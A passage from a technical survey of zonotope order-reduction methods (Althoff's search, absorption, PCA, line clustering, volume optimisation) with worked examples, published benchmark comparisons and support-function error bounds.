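Any invertible matrix A would give a valid enclosure that touches the original on every side, though perhaps only at a corner. Althoff takes the columns of A from the generators so that the two sets share whole stretches of boundary. If the generators are in general position, every choice of n − 1 of them spans two opposite facets of the zonotope, which are flat faces of dimension n − 1 (sides, in the plane). Each facet of the parallelotope is parallel to n − 1 columns of A, so the zonotope has a facet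 parallel to it. Since the sets also touch, the two facets lie in the same plane, and the support-function gap is zero in the direction perpendicular to them. In the example, both sets have a horizontal top side at height 9, which is 10 units long in the original and 17.3 in the parallelogram.

These facets matter when a program needs to describe a zonotope by planes. *Computing Reachable Sets of Hybrid Systems*, by Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, combines zonotopes with polytopes because zonotopes are hard to intersect with the boundaries at which a system switches its dynamics. A zonotope with p generators in n dimensions can have 2 · C(p, n − 1) facets, where C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the p generators. For 60 generators in ten dimensions, this is about 30 billion. In his dissertation, Althoff instead intersects several enclosing parallelotopes, each with 2n facets. In six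 dimensions, this took 0.06 seconds with four parallelotopes. Reducing the zonotope while keeping its four longest generators, then converting the result to planes, took 1.6 seconds and gave a slightly looser enclosure.

To reach an order above 1, the program keeps the longest generators and encloses only the rest in a parallelotope. To reduce the running example to four generators, it keeps (4,4) and (5,0) and encloses the other three. The smallest parallelogram for them uses (2,3) and (1,−1), lengthened by factors of 1.2 and 1.4 to cover (0,1). The reduced zonotope has generators (4,4), (5,0), (2.4,3.6) and (1.4,−1.4) and an area of 277.6, compared with 280 under Girard's rule.

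### The search and its cost

The simplest way to find A is to try every choice of n generators, compute the parallelotope for each and keep the smallest. All candidates enclose the same zonotope, so comparing them takes only one determinant each and doesn't require the zonotope's own volume. In the running example, the ten pairs give areas from 312 to 936. The largest area comes from (4,4) and (2,3), which point in similar directions.

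In n dimensions, p generators give C(p, n) choices. In six dimensions, 12 generators give 924 choices and 36 give about 1.9 million. Kopetzki and colleagues measured average times of 0.27 seconds and 556 seconds for these cases, or about 3,500 choices per second in both. At that rate, 50 generators in ten dimensions would take about a month.

Althoff therefore searches only among the n + κ longest generators and uses κ = 8 in his experiments. This leaves 45 choices in the plane, 3,003 in six dimensions, 43,758 in ten and 3.1 million in twenty. With κ fixed at 8, the count grows as a polynomial of degree 8 in n. Kopetzki and colleagues report that this version takes about 0.9 seconds in six dimensions, 15 seconds in ten and five minutes in fifteen. That is usually too slow for a reachability computation that reduces the order at every step.

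A second shortcut ranks the choices by |det A|. Generators that span a large volume should need less lengthening, so the program computes the parallelotope only for the n + 3 choices with the largest determinants. It keeps several because the largest determinant may not give the smallest parallelotope. In the running example, the largest determinant, 20, belongs to (4,4) and (5,0), whose parallelogram has an area of 324, while the best pair has a determinant of 15. A variant of this shortcut took Kopetzki and colleagues about 0.25 seconds in ten dimensions and 4 seconds in fifteen. The shortcut still computes a determinant for every choice, so it reduces the work per choice but not the number of choices.

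Althoff himself points out a flaw in preselecting by length. Replacing a generator with two copies of half its length leaves the set unchanged but can change which generators the search considers. In the running example, (4,4) is the longest generator, but if it were replaced with two copies of (2,2), they would rank third and fourth.

### Why constrained zonotopes needed a cheaper method

The 2016 method was first developed for constrained zonotopes. *Constrained zonotopes* (Scott, Raimondo and colleagues, 2016) defines these as zonotopes whose coefficients β₁, …, βₚ can be constrained by linear equations. They are useful in observers, which intersect a predicted set with the set of states that fit a measurement. The intersection of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope, but it is always a constrained zonotope.

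An ordinary reduction does not account for the equations, so the method first turns each equation into an extra coordinate that must equal zero. Without that requirement, the result is an ordinary zonotope in a higher dimension, called the lifted zonotope. The program reduces the lifted zonotope and then takes the slice where all the extra coordinates are zero.

Using Combastel's box for the reduction frequently caused severe overestimation. For example, let the state be x = β₁ + 0.1β₃, with the equation β₁ + 0.1β₂ = 0. The equation keeps β₁ between −0.1 and 0.1, so x ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. The lifted zonotope has the generators (1,1), (0,0.1) and (0.1,0), where the second coordinate stands for the equation. Boxing all three gives (1.1,0) and (0,1.1), so the slice at zero runs from −1.1 to 1.1, which is 5.5 times the true width. This happens because the box treats the two coordinates as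 independent and so loses the link between the state and the equation that the generator (1,1) provided.

Althoff's search with κ = 8 did much better, but it was too slow for problems with ten states and ten equations. For problems of that size, the lifted zonotope has 20 dimensions, so there are 3.1 million choices. Even at the speed that Kopetzki and colleagues later measured in fifteen dimensions, one reduction would take about half an hour. Scott and colleagues' observer for ten states, which kept up to three equations after each reduction, took less than 50 milliseconds per time step.

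### Absorbing one generator at a time

Their replacement works on any zonotope whose generators span all n dimensions. (If they do not, the program falls back on Combastel's box.) It first picks n linearly independent generators t₁, …, tₙ, the basis, and then removes surplus generators one at a time. To remove a generator v, the program writes it in the basis as

v = r₁t₁ + … + rₙtₙ

and multiplies each tᵢ by 1 + |rᵢ|.

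The enclosure is valid because any multiple βv equals βr₁t₁ + … + βrₙtₙ. Adding it to β₁t₁ + … + βₙtₙ gives each tᵢ the total coefficient βᵢ + βrᵢ, which lies between −(1 + |rᵢ|) and 1 + |rᵢ|. The longer basis vectors therefore cover every point that the original basis vectors and v generate together.

The lengthening rule comes from *Recursive state bounding by parallelotopes* (Chisci, Garulli and Zappa, 1996), which describes an observer that encloses the state in a minimum-volume parallelotope at each step. As Scott and colleagues state the theorem, this rule gives the smallest parallelotope around the n + 1 generators t₁, …, tₙ and v, provided no |rᵢ| exceeds 1.

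Gauss–Jordan elimination, the usual procedure for solving linear equations, gives both the basis and the coefficients. It transforms the generator matrix until n of its columns form an identity matrix. The original generators in those columns form the basis, and the remaining columns hold the coefficients of the surplus generators. At each step, the program picks a pivot from the part of the matrix not yet reduced, and the pivot's column joins the basis. The pivot is the entry that is largest relative to the largest absolute entry in its row.

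The program then absorbs the surplus generator v that increases the volume least. Before absorption, the basis vectors and v span a volume of 2ⁿ · |det T| · (1 + |r₁| + … + |rₙ|), where T is the matrix of basis vectors and r₁, …, rₙ are the coordinates of v in that basis. After absorption, the volume is 2ⁿ · |det T| · (1 + |r₁|) · … · (1 + |rₙ|). In the plane, the increase is 4 · |det T| · |r₁r₂|, which is zero if v is parallel to a basis vector. Girard's score has a similar effect in the coordinate frame.

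Removing k of p generators takes O(n²p + knp) operations. The first term covers the elimination, which the program performs only once. The second covers the search for the next v and the updates after each absorption, when the program divides the i-th coefficient of every remaining surplus generator by 1 + |rᵢ| because tᵢ has grown by that factor. For the six-state control loop with 2,000 generators, reducing to order 10 means removing 1,940 generators, which takes about 23 million operations by this formula.

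If the program absorbs every surplus generator, the result is Althoff's parallelotope with the basis vectors as the columns of A. Krsmanović and colleagues likewise describe absorption as enclosing the generators in a box aligned with the frame of the basis. Its sides are parallel to the basis vectors and merge with them, so absorption adds no new generators. The two methods differ mainly in how they choose the frame.

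Scott and colleagues report that the new method performed comparably to Althoff's. Their published experiments do not isolate this comparison, because they test complete observers and use the new reduction in every zonotope-based one.

### The running example

For the five generators of the running example, the elimination picks the basis (4,4) and (5,0). The surplus generators have these coefficients:

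| Surplus generator | r₁, for (4,4) | r₂, for (5,0) | \|r₁r₂\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,3) | 0.75 | −0.2 | 0.15 |
| (0,1) | 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| (1,−1) | −0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

The program absorbs (0,1), which has the smallest product. It multiplies (4,4) by 1.25 and (5,0) by 1.2, so the four generators are now (5,5), (6,0), (2,3) and (1,−1). The absolute values of their pairwise determinants are 30, 5, 10, 18, 6 and 5, which add up to 74, so the area is 4 × 74 = 296.

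| Set | Area | Hausdorff distance to the original | Half-widths of the interval hull | The same after a 45° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 276 | 0 | 12 and 9 | 6.4 and 13.4 |
| Search for the best surplus frame | 277.6 | 0.8 | 12.8 and 9 | 6.4 and 13.4 |
| Girard's rule | 280 | 1.4 | 12 and 9 | 6.4 and 14.8 |
| Absorption into (4,4) and (5,0) | 296 | 2.0 | 14 and 9 | 6.4 and 14.8 |

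Absorption increases the area by 7%, or 20 units. The selection rule accounts for only 4 of these units (4 × 20 × 0.05). The other 16 arise because the longer basis vectors also span larger parallelograms with (2,3) and (1,−1), an effect the rule does not include.

Boxing must replace n + 1 generators with n axis-aligned ones to reduce the count by one, so it discards n + 1 directions. Absorption discards only the direction of v, although it lengthens up to n other generators. Boxing leaves the interval hull unchanged, whereas absorption usually enlarges it. In this example, absorption increases the hull's first half-width from 12 to 14.

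Absorption instead preserves the set's extent in each direction perpendicular to n − 1 of the basis vectors. In the example, these directions are the vertical, perpendicular to (5,0), and the diagonal (1,−1)/√2, perpendicular to (4,4), so the half-widths there stay at 9 and 6.4. After the 45° rotation, absorption and Girard's rule give the same half-widths.

Absorption is also less sensitive to the choice of coordinates. If the program multiplies the basis and v by the same invertible matrix, the coefficients r₁, …, rₙ do not change. For a given basis, the result therefore does not depend on whether the program reduces the set before or after that linear map, or on whether a state is in metres or millimetres.

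### When the basis is nearly singular

The best frame found by the search and the frame (4,4), (5,0) both remove the generator (0,1), so their areas, 277.6 and 296, differ only because of the basis. Absorbing (0,1) into (4,4) and (2,3) would give a much larger area of 396, with half-widths of 16 and 13.

The error has no upper limit as the basis vectors become parallel. Take the generators (1,0), (1,0.01) and (0,1), with the first two as the basis. They differ only slightly, so the program needs large multiples of both to produce a vertical vector:

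(0,1) = −100 · (1,0) + 100 · (1,0.01).

Absorbing (0,1) into the basis (1,0) and (1,0.01) lengthens both basis vectors by a factor of 101 and raises the set's horizontal half-width from 2 to 202. If the basis is (1,0) and (0,1) instead, absorbing (1,0.01) leaves the half-widths unchanged and increases the area by only 0.5%.

The pivot rule is meant to avoid such bases, and in this case it does. Scott and colleagues state that the rule keeps every coefficient at or below 1, but it does not always do so. For the generators (1,0), (0.9,1) and (0.9,−0.9), an entry in each row ties for first pivot. Starting with the first row gives the basis (1,0) and (0.9,1), in which (0.9,−0.9) has coefficients 1.71 and −0.9. The enclosure is still valid, but it no longer meets the condition for minimum volume. Its area is 20.6, compared with 14.4 for the original zonotope. Replacing (1,0) with (0.9,−0.9) in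 the basis would reduce the enclosure's area to 16.5.

A basis that meets the condition always exists. By Cramer's rule, each coefficient is a ratio of two determinants. The denominator is the determinant of the basis, and the numerator is the determinant with v in place of one basis vector. If the basis has the largest determinant of any choice of n generators, no coefficient can exceed 1 in absolute value. Checking every choice would bring back the combinatorial search that the elimination was meant to avoid. A program could instead swap v into the basis whenever a coefficient exceeds 1, which increases the determinant.

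Even coefficients of at most 1 allow a large error in high dimensions. If all n coefficients equal 1, absorption doubles every basis vector and multiplies the volume of the basis parallelotope by 2ⁿ, but the zonotope formed by the n + 1 generators has only n + 1 times the parallelotope's original volume. In ten dimensions, the enclosure then has about 93 times the true volume, equivalent to being 57% too long in each dimension. The selection rule absorbs such generators last, but an aggressive reduction eventually absorbs them too. Krsmanović and colleagues observe that shear can also build up in the basis over many steps and make each absorption add more error.

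## PCA, clustering, optimisation and the published comparisons

Absorption and Althoff's search take their directions from single generators, and two generators that point almost the same way can make the over-approximation much larger. In 2017, Kopetzki and colleagues proposed three other ways to find a frame. PCA computes perpendicular directions from all the generators at once. Line clustering groups similar generators and takes one direction from each group. The third method chooses the directions by numerical optimisation.

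All of these enclose the whole zonotope in a parallelotope or, for orders above 1, only its surplus generators.

### PCA: a rectangular box turned to fit

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points is most and least spread out. Here the points are the tips of the generators and of their negatives, so their average is the origin. The program takes three steps:

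1. Compute the n × n matrix GGᵀ.
2. Take its singular value decomposition, which gives a matrix U whose columns are n perpendicular directions of length 1.
3. Multiply every generator by Uᵀ, replace the result by its interval hull, and multiply the hull by U.

The first column of U is the unit vector u with the largest sum of squares (u·g₁)² + … + (u·gₚ)². Each later column maximises the same sum among unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier columns. Because the columns are perpendicular unit vectors, the inverse of U is Uᵀ, so the program doesn't have to invert a matrix, and U can't be nearly singular.

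The method also requires little computation. For the six-state control loop with 2,000 generators, computing GGᵀ and UᵀG takes about 150,000 multiplications, and decomposing a 6 × 6 matrix adds very little.

By Hadamard's inequality for determinants, the PCA frame has the smallest product of the n sums of squares (u·g₁)² + … + (u·gₚ)², one for each axis u, among all perpendicular frames. The volume of the box depends instead on the product of its n half-widths, which are the sums of absolute values |u·g₁| + … + |u·gₚ|. A different frame may make this product smaller, so PCA does not necessarily minimise the volume.

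In the running example, Girard's selection keeps the generators (4,4) and (2,3), leaving a surplus of (5,0), (0,1) and (1,−1). For the surplus, GGᵀ has diagonal entries 26 and 2 and off-diagonal entries −1. Its main direction is (0.999, −0.042), about 2.4° below the x-axis. In the frame aligned with this direction, the box has half-widths 6.08 and 2.16, so its generators are (6.07, −0.25) and (0.09, 2.16). Together with the kept generators, they give six determinants whose absolute values sum to about 73.5, so the area of the reduced zonotope is about 294.

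Girard's axis-aligned box gave 280, so turning the box made the result worse. This is expected because Girard's rule selects surplus generators that fit an axis-aligned box. Combastel's rule ignores direction and leaves (2,3), (0,1) and (1,−1) as the surplus. PCA then turns the box by about 60°, and the area falls from 368 to 302. How much PCA helps therefore depends on which generators the program has set aside.

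The name "PCA reduction" also covers two procedures. Krsmanović and colleagues describe it as boxing in the principal frame of the surplus generators, the version above. Zhu and colleagues call it one of the most widely used reductions that box in a transformed frame, but they take the frame from all generators of the input zonotope. In the running example, that frame is tilted by 33°, mostly because of (4,4) and (2,3), which the reduction doesn't box. Boxing Girard's surplus in this frame gives an area of 343.

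### Clustering generators around lines

Line clustering drops the requirement that the directions be perpendicular. It adapts k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k groups around k averages. Ordinary averages do not work for generators, because g and −g describe the same generator but would cancel out. Kopetzki and colleagues therefore represent each group by a line through the origin. If l is a vector of length 1 along the line, the distance from a generator g to the line is

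d(l, g) = ‖g − (l·g)l‖₂.

The algorithm looks for n groups, one for each column of the frame A:

1. Pick n generators at random and use them as the first n lines.
2. Assign every generator to the nearest line.
3. Replace each line by the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to the generators in its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the lines stop moving.
5. Enclose the zonotope in a parallelotope with sides along the n lines, and compute its volume.

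Step 3 is a small PCA. By Pythagoras' theorem, the line with the smallest total squared distance to the group also has the largest total squared projection, so it is the group's first principal direction. The result depends on the random start, so the program runs the procedure several times (ten in the experiments) and keeps the smallest parallelotope.

For Girard's surplus in the running example, the algorithm can end in either of two groupings:

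| Groups | Generators of the parallelogram | Area of the parallelogram | Area of the reduced zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,0) alone; (0,1) with (1,−1) | (6, 0) and (1.24, −2) | 48 | 315 |
| (5,0) with (1,−1); (0,1) alone | (6, −0.24) and (0, 2.16) | 51.8 | 293 |

The program keeps the first grouping because its parallelogram is smaller, but that grouping gives the larger reduced zonotope. The reduced zonotope's area also includes the determinants of pairs with one kept and one new generator. The vector (1.24, −2) is closer to perpendicular to (4,4) and (2,3) than a vertical vector is, so these pairs increase the area by more than the smaller parallelogram reduces it. Comparing the volumes of the reduced zonotopes would avoid the mistake, but computing each volume takes far more than one determinant when the dimension and the number of kept generators are large.

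Kopetzki and colleagues also combine PCA and line clustering in HybridPC, which runs both and returns the smaller parallelotope. The result is therefore never larger than PCA's, and HybridPC takes about as long as clustering alone.

### Minimising the volume directly

The third approach treats the parallelotope itself as the unknown. Let C be its n × n generator matrix, so that its volume is 2ⁿ · |det C|. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the parallelotope into a box with half-width 1 in every coordinate. It therefore contains the original zonotope exactly when the interval hull of the transformed zonotope fits inside that box. With both centres at the origin, the problem is to

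minimise |det C| subject to Σⱼ |(C⁻¹G)ᵢⱼ| ≤ 1 for every i from 1 to n.

Checking whether one zonotope contains another is NP-hard in general, but here the outer set is a parallelotope. It has only n pairs of opposite facets, so one constraint per pair is enough.

Kopetzki and colleagues solve the problem with fmincon, a general-purpose solver in MATLAB, starting from the PCA box. The problem is not convex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum instead of the smallest parallelotope. It can also perform poorly when C is close to singular. A second version writes C as USVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and S diagonal, and optimises these factors instead. The inverse of C then follows from the factors, but this version needs extra constraints to keep U and V orthogonal.

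The constraints also explain when Althoff's exhaustive search is already optimal. If all but one row of C⁻¹ are fixed, the determinant is linear in the remaining row, so the best choice for that row is at a corner of its allowed region. Each corner corresponds to a facet of the zonotope, so some smallest parallelotope has every facet lying against a facet of the zonotope.

In the plane, a zonotope's facets are its sides, and each side is parallel to a generator. Searching all pairs of generators therefore always finds the smallest enclosing parallelogram, which has area 312 for the whole running example.

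In higher dimensions, each facet of the zonotope is spanned by n − 1 generators, and the edges where the parallelotope's facets meet need not be parallel to any generator. A search limited to generator directions can therefore miss the best parallelotope. Searching through the facets instead would be impractical, because a zonotope with 36 generators in six dimensions can have 376,992 pairs of parallel facets, from which the search would have to choose six pairs.

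But even the smallest parallelotope around the surplus may not give the smallest reduced zonotope. For Girard's surplus in the running example, the smallest area is 48, and every parallelogram with generators (6,0) and (t,−2) attains it for t between 0 and 2. Adding the kept generators gives an area of 280 + 28t, which ranges from Girard's 280 at t = 0 to 336 at t = 2. An optimiser that minimises only the area around the surplus could return any of these parallelograms.

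Optimising the whole reduced zonotope would require a containment condition for orders above 1. A known sufficient condition is that G = HΓ, where H is the generator matrix of the larger zonotope and the absolute entries in each row of Γ sum to at most 1. When H is the square matrix C, Γ = C⁻¹G and the condition is the one above. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* bases its reduction on linear containment conditions and lets the user choose any reduced order. Its example reduces a zonotope in the plane from order 6 to order 2 over a series of iterations. The paper also covers inner approximations, which Kopetzki and colleagues left open and Lützow, Kochdumper and Althoff (2025) returned to in *Underapproximative Methods for the Order Reduction of Zonotopes*.

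### The test on random zonotopes

Kopetzki and colleagues compared these methods with boxing and with Althoff's search, running everything in MATLAB on a laptop. They generated 100 random zonotopes for each combination of dimension and order. The generators' directions were uniformly distributed over the sphere, and their lengths were uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. Gaussian and gamma-distributed lengths changed the results only slightly. Every method reduced every zonotope to order 1, provided that it finished in reasonable time and needed no more than 10 GB of memory.

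The table gives R, the n-th root of the volume ratio, for two of the settings. Each value is a mean over the 100 zonotopes, with the worst case beside it.

| Method | 3 dimensions, order 2: mean R | Worst R | Time (s) | 6 dimensions, order 6: mean R | Worst R | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.647 | 2.507 | under 0.0005 | 1.666 | 1.819 | under 0.0005 |
| PCA | 1.374 | 1.552 | under 0.0005 | 1.586 | 1.650 | 0.001 |
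| Line clustering | 1.302 | 4.412 | 0.081 | 2.472 | 21.792 | 0.179 |
| Hybrid of PCA and clustering | 1.206 | 1.460 | 0.081 | 1.579 | 1.650 | 0.180 |
| Optimisation, direct | 1.122 | 2.189 | 0.504 | 1.389 | 1.446 | 3.407 |
| Optimisation, factored | 1.249 | 1.515 | 1.252 | 1.424 | 1.650 | 8.476 |
| Search, n + 8 longest generators | 1.099 | 1.208 | 0.006 | 1.487 | 1.638 | 0.866 |
| Search, all generators | 1.099 | 1.208 | 0.007 | 1.446 | 1.488 | 555.6 |

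Because R is the nth root of the volume ratio, it makes differences in volume look small. In six dimensions, R = 1.586 for PCA corresponds to an enclosure with 1.586⁶ ≈ 16 times the original volume. The factor is about 21 for the box, 9 for the full search and 7 for direct optimisation. Direct optimisation gives a smaller enclosure than the full search because it can use directions that no generator has.

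It also takes 3.4 seconds, while the full search takes over nine minutes. But an analysis that used it at each of 1,000 steps would still spend almost an hour on reductions, compared with about one second in total for PCA.

Clustering is the least reliable method in the table. In three dimensions its mean is better than PCA's, but its worst enclosure has 4.412³ ≈ 86 times the true volume. In six dimensions the worst has about 100 million times the true volume, even though the program kept the best of ten runs. Kopetzki and colleagues report these failures as rare cases without tracing their cause. The likely cause is a nearly singular frame, because nothing in the algorithm stops three lines from lying almost in one plane. In three dimensions the hybrid removes the failures and keeps most of the benefit. In six dimensions it is barely better than PCA, and from ten dimensions on, its mean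 matches PCA's to three decimal places, so clustering almost never produces the smaller set.

The direct optimiser occasionally fails too. In three dimensions and order 4, its median R is 1.153, but its mean is 1.289 and its worst case is 5.035. PCA's R never exceeded 1.427 on the same zonotopes. Since the optimiser starts from the PCA box, it must sometimes have returned a much larger set. Keeping the PCA box in those cases would require one comparison of determinants.

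### Ten dimensions and more

From ten dimensions on, the scores are relative to the interval hull, so a value below 1 means that a method beats the box:

| Method | 10 dimensions, order 5 | 10 dimensions, order 15 | 15 dimensions, order 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.933 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Optimisation, direct | 0.847 | 0.922 | 0.915 |
| Optimisation, factored | 0.798 | 0.907 | 0.977 |
| Search, n + 8 longest generators | 0.894 | 1.107 | 1.232 |

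At order 15, the search among the longest generators gives a worse result than an ordinary box in both dimensions tested. In 15 dimensions, the search takes almost five minutes, compared with 31 seconds for direct optimisation and a millisecond for PCA. It considers only 23 of the 225 generators in that case, and a frame made from a few random generators is usually skewed.

From about 20 dimensions, only PCA and boxing remain fast enough. In 60 dimensions and order 30, PCA takes 6 milliseconds and scores 0.976. The PCA box therefore has only 0.976⁶⁰ ≈ 0.23 times the interval hull's volume, although it is just 2.4% narrower per dimension. For a safety proof, the difference in width is usually more relevant, because a false alarm depends on how far the set reaches in one direction. A fourfold difference in volume can come from 60 reductions in width that are each too small to matter.

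Based on these results, the paper suggests exhaustive search in two dimensions or for zonotopes of order 2, optimisation for dimensions above 4 and orders above 2, and PCA for 20 or more dimensions. The mean PCA result was tighter than the box in every setting, but in several settings the worst PCA result was larger than the box, by up to 0.6% per dimension. The paper's description of PCA as consistently tighter than the box therefore holds only for the means.

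The recommendations apply to reductions to order 1, where every generator belongs to the surplus. Girard's and Combastel's rules are then the same, because there is nothing to select. Kopetzki and colleagues chose this setting because it shows the differences between enclosures most clearly, and they note that every method extends to higher orders in the same way. But in the running example, PCA's box does better than the axis-aligned one at order 1 (420 against 432) and worse at order 2 with Girard's selection (294 against 280), so a ranking at order 1 need not hold at the orders that tools use. Kopetzki and colleagues also leave absorption out of the test and do not discuss it.

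### Random zonotopes are nearly round

PCA's advantage over the box method shrinks steadily as the order grows, more because of the test sets than because of PCA itself. In 15 dimensions, it falls from 7% per dimension at order 5 to 0.1% at order 300.

If the generators point in random directions, each term |u·gᵢ| of the support function has the same average value for every direction u. When there are many generators, the sum of all p terms is close to p times that average, so the zonotope extends almost equally far in every direction and is nearly a ball. The smallest rectangular box around a ball has the same volume in any orientation. PCA's directions then depend on small random irregularities in the generators.

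Chalkis, Emiris and Fisikopoulos (2019) observed the same effect in *Practical volume estimation by a new annealing schedule for cooling convex bodies*, whose algorithm estimates a set's volume by comparing it with a sequence of simpler bodies. For random zonotopes of high order, balls worked best as the comparison bodies, and the algorithm needed fewer of them as the order increased, eventually only one. Balls were a poor choice for low orders, up to about 4, where the algorithm used polytopes built from the generator matrix instead.

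The ball also supplies a useful reference value, because no parallelotope around a ball is smaller than a cube. The cube's R is about 1.24 in three dimensions and 1.52 in six. The measured values approach these limits from both sides:

| Setting | Order 2 | Order 4 | Order 6 | Limit for a ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dimensions, box | 1.647 | 1.387 | 1.329 | 1.24 |
| 3 dimensions, search over all generators | 1.099 | 1.158 | 1.178 | 1.24 |
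| 6 dimensions, box | 2.108 | 1.747 | 1.666 | 1.52 |
| 6 dimensions, direct optimisation | 1.333 | 1.354 | 1.389 | 1.52 |

As the order of the original zonotope rises, it loses the corners and long diagonals that a box fits badly, so the box method improves. It also loses the flat sides that the better methods exploit, so their results get worse. Near the limit, most of the error comes from reducing to order 1, whichever method is used. A cube around a six-dimensional ball has 12 times the ball's volume, and in 60 dimensions the cube's R is about 3.9. The PCA score of 0.976 relative to the box doesn't show this error, because both enclosures are far larger than the set.

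Reachable sets are often elongated, because a few long generators dominate them and strong coupling between states can align those generators. For example, the generators (10,10), (10,9) and (9,10) form a thin zonotope along the diagonal with an area of 156. Its interval hull has an area of 3,364, and its PCA box has an area of 232. R is 4.64 for the interval hull and 1.22 for the PCA box, a far wider gap than any between the two methods' mean scores on random zonotopes. On sets like this, PCA should do much better than the published averages suggest, provided that the long generators are part of the surplus.

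### Later comparisons

Yang and Scott published *A comparison of zonotope order reduction techniques* in the control journal Automatica in 2018. The article belongs mainly to research on state estimation and fault detection, as do most of the papers that cite it. Scott had helped develop absorption for the same field.

Tighter methods did not displace the simplest one. *Ellipsotopes* (2021), which introduces a set representation combining ellipsoids and zonotopes, still describes boxing a subset of the generators as the most common approach.

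In *Robust Explicit Model Predictive Control for Hybrid Linear Systems with Parameter Uncertainties*, Balakhnov, Savin and Klimchik (2023) compare the methods on sets from an actual control problem and find hardly any difference between them. They design controllers for systems that switch between different dynamics, and their test case is an inverted pendulum that can hit an elastic wall. The state has two dimensions, angle and angular velocity. The pendulum's length and inertia and the wall's properties are uncertain.

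Their design method computes the controller and all the reachable sets together, in a single optimisation problem. This rules out most reductions, because the generators are unknowns that cannot be sorted by length beforehand, and sorting them inside the problem would destroy its convexity. Their reduction, ReaZOR, therefore selects generators by their position in the list. It keeps the first generators, encloses the last ones in a box, and puts the box's generators at the front of the new list, which pushes the kept generators towards the back.

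In their example, ReaZOR reduces the generators (4,4), (2,1), (2,0), (1,2) and (1,1) to four. It boxes the last three into (4,0) and (0,3) and returns (4,0), (0,3), (4,4) and (2,1). The next step adds a disturbance generator (1,1) at the end, and ReaZOR then keeps (4,0) and (0,3) and boxes (4,4), (2,1) and (1,1) into (7,0) and (0,6). After these two reductions, every generator lies along an axis, so the set is a box with half-widths 11 and 9. ReaZOR loses the long diagonal generator (4,4), which both Girard's and Combastel's rules would have kept in the first reduction. In exchange, axis-aligned disturbances no longer lengthen the list, because the program can add them to the existing box generators.

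For the comparison, Balakhnov and colleagues took the sequence of sets from the finished pendulum design. At each step they reduced the same unreduced zonotope with seven methods and measured by how many percent its volume grew. Six of the methods came from CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis:

| Method | Mean volume error | Largest volume error |
|---|---|---|
| Girard, Combastel, PCA and two volume-minimising methods | 0.673% | 1.995% |
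| Absorption (Scott and colleagues) | 0.674% | 1.995% |
| ReaZOR | 0.675% | 1.981% |

These figures suggest that ReaZOR loses almost nothing by ignoring the lengths of the generators, at least on this system. They are weak evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter in general, because the sets have only two dimensions and ReaZOR had already shaped them during the design. Sets shaped this way contain many axis-aligned generators, which a box encloses without error, so the other methods had little left to improve.

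Like the random test, the comparison is also limited because it never applies a method to that method's own earlier result, which a reachability analysis would do hundreds of times. The sets come from a whole trajectory, but at each step every method starts from the same set.

The rotating square with disturbances shows that the error from a single reduction can be a poor guide to the error after many. After the first step, the zonotope consists of a tilted square of half-width 1 and an axis-aligned one of half-width 0.1, and GGᵀ is 1.01 times the identity matrix. Any perpendicular axes are then principal axes, so PCA may well return the coordinate axes. The resulting box has R ≈ 1.33, which would be ordinary for PCA in the three-dimensional test. If the program reduces to order 1 in this way at every step, the half-width after one full turn is 19.6, as with ordinary boxing. Absorbing each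 disturbance into the larger square gives the true value, 1.97. Krsmanović and colleagues call the existing reduction methods static because they do not account for what happens to the set afterwards.

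## How large the error can be

The published comparisons show how tight each method was on particular test sets, but they cannot rule out much worse results on others. Support functions give the exact error of a single reduction in every direction, for every zonotope, but how these errors accumulate over many steps has to be analyzed separately.

### The error in each direction

The support function of a centred zonotope in direction u is the sum of |u·g| over its generators g. Reduction leaves the kept generators unchanged, so their terms cancel in the gap ρ_Ẑ(u) − ρ_Z(u), and the gap depends only on the surplus generators.

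In direction u, the box that replaces the surplus extends as far as the sum of |u|·|g| over the surplus generators, where |u| and |g| are the vectors with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The gap is therefore

gap(u) = Σ ( |u|·|g| − |u·g| ), summed over the surplus generators g.

Each term measures the cancellation lost by adding the absolute values of the numbers uₖgₖ, as |u|·|g| does, instead of adding them with their signs, as u·g does. The term is zero whenever no two of these numbers have opposite signs. Along a coordinate axis, at most one of them is nonzero, so boxing never changes the range of a single state.

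Evaluating the gap in one direction takes about one multiplication per entry of the surplus generators. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (Raghuraman and Koeln, 2020) uses the same kind of sum to check whether a zonotope reaches a given plane. A user who knows where the unsafe states begin can therefore compute the exact loss of safety margin before accepting a reduction.

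By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap in any unit direction is at most the length of the vector Σ|g|, which points from the centre of the box to one of its corners. In the running example, Girard's surplus (5,0), (0,1), (1,−1) gives Σ|g| = (6,2), so the Hausdorff distance is at most about 6.3. The true value is about 1.4. The bound is loose because it counts (5,0) and (0,1) in full, although boxing them adds no error.

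Girard's score gives a better bound in such cases. At worst, the product involving a generator's largest entry has the opposite sign to all the others. The generator's term is then at most twice the sum of the other products' absolute values, and so at most 2(‖g‖₁ − ‖g‖∞). The Hausdorff distance is therefore at most twice the sum of the surplus generators' scores, which is 2 in the example. Girard's rule minimises this bound because it boxes the generators with the smallest scores.

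The corner bound is much closer when the surplus is large and its directions are spread evenly over the sphere. The Hausdorff distance is then (1 − 1/√n) times the bound, which is 59% in six dimensions and 90% in 100.

### Rotated frames and absorption

The same calculation works for any frame. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the frame vectors, and write each surplus generator as g = r₁a₁ + … + rₙaₙ. Enclosing the surplus in a parallelotope with sides along the frame vectors gives

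gap(u) = Σ ( |r₁|·|u·a₁| + … + |rₙ|·|u·aₙ| − |u·g| ).

For ordinary boxing, the aᵢ are the coordinate axes and the rᵢ are the entries of g. For PCA, the aᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors and rᵢ = aᵢ·g. For absorption, the aᵢ are the basis vectors tᵢ, and the sum runs over the absorbed generators. In every case, the gap is zero in the n directions perpendicular to all but one of the aᵢ.

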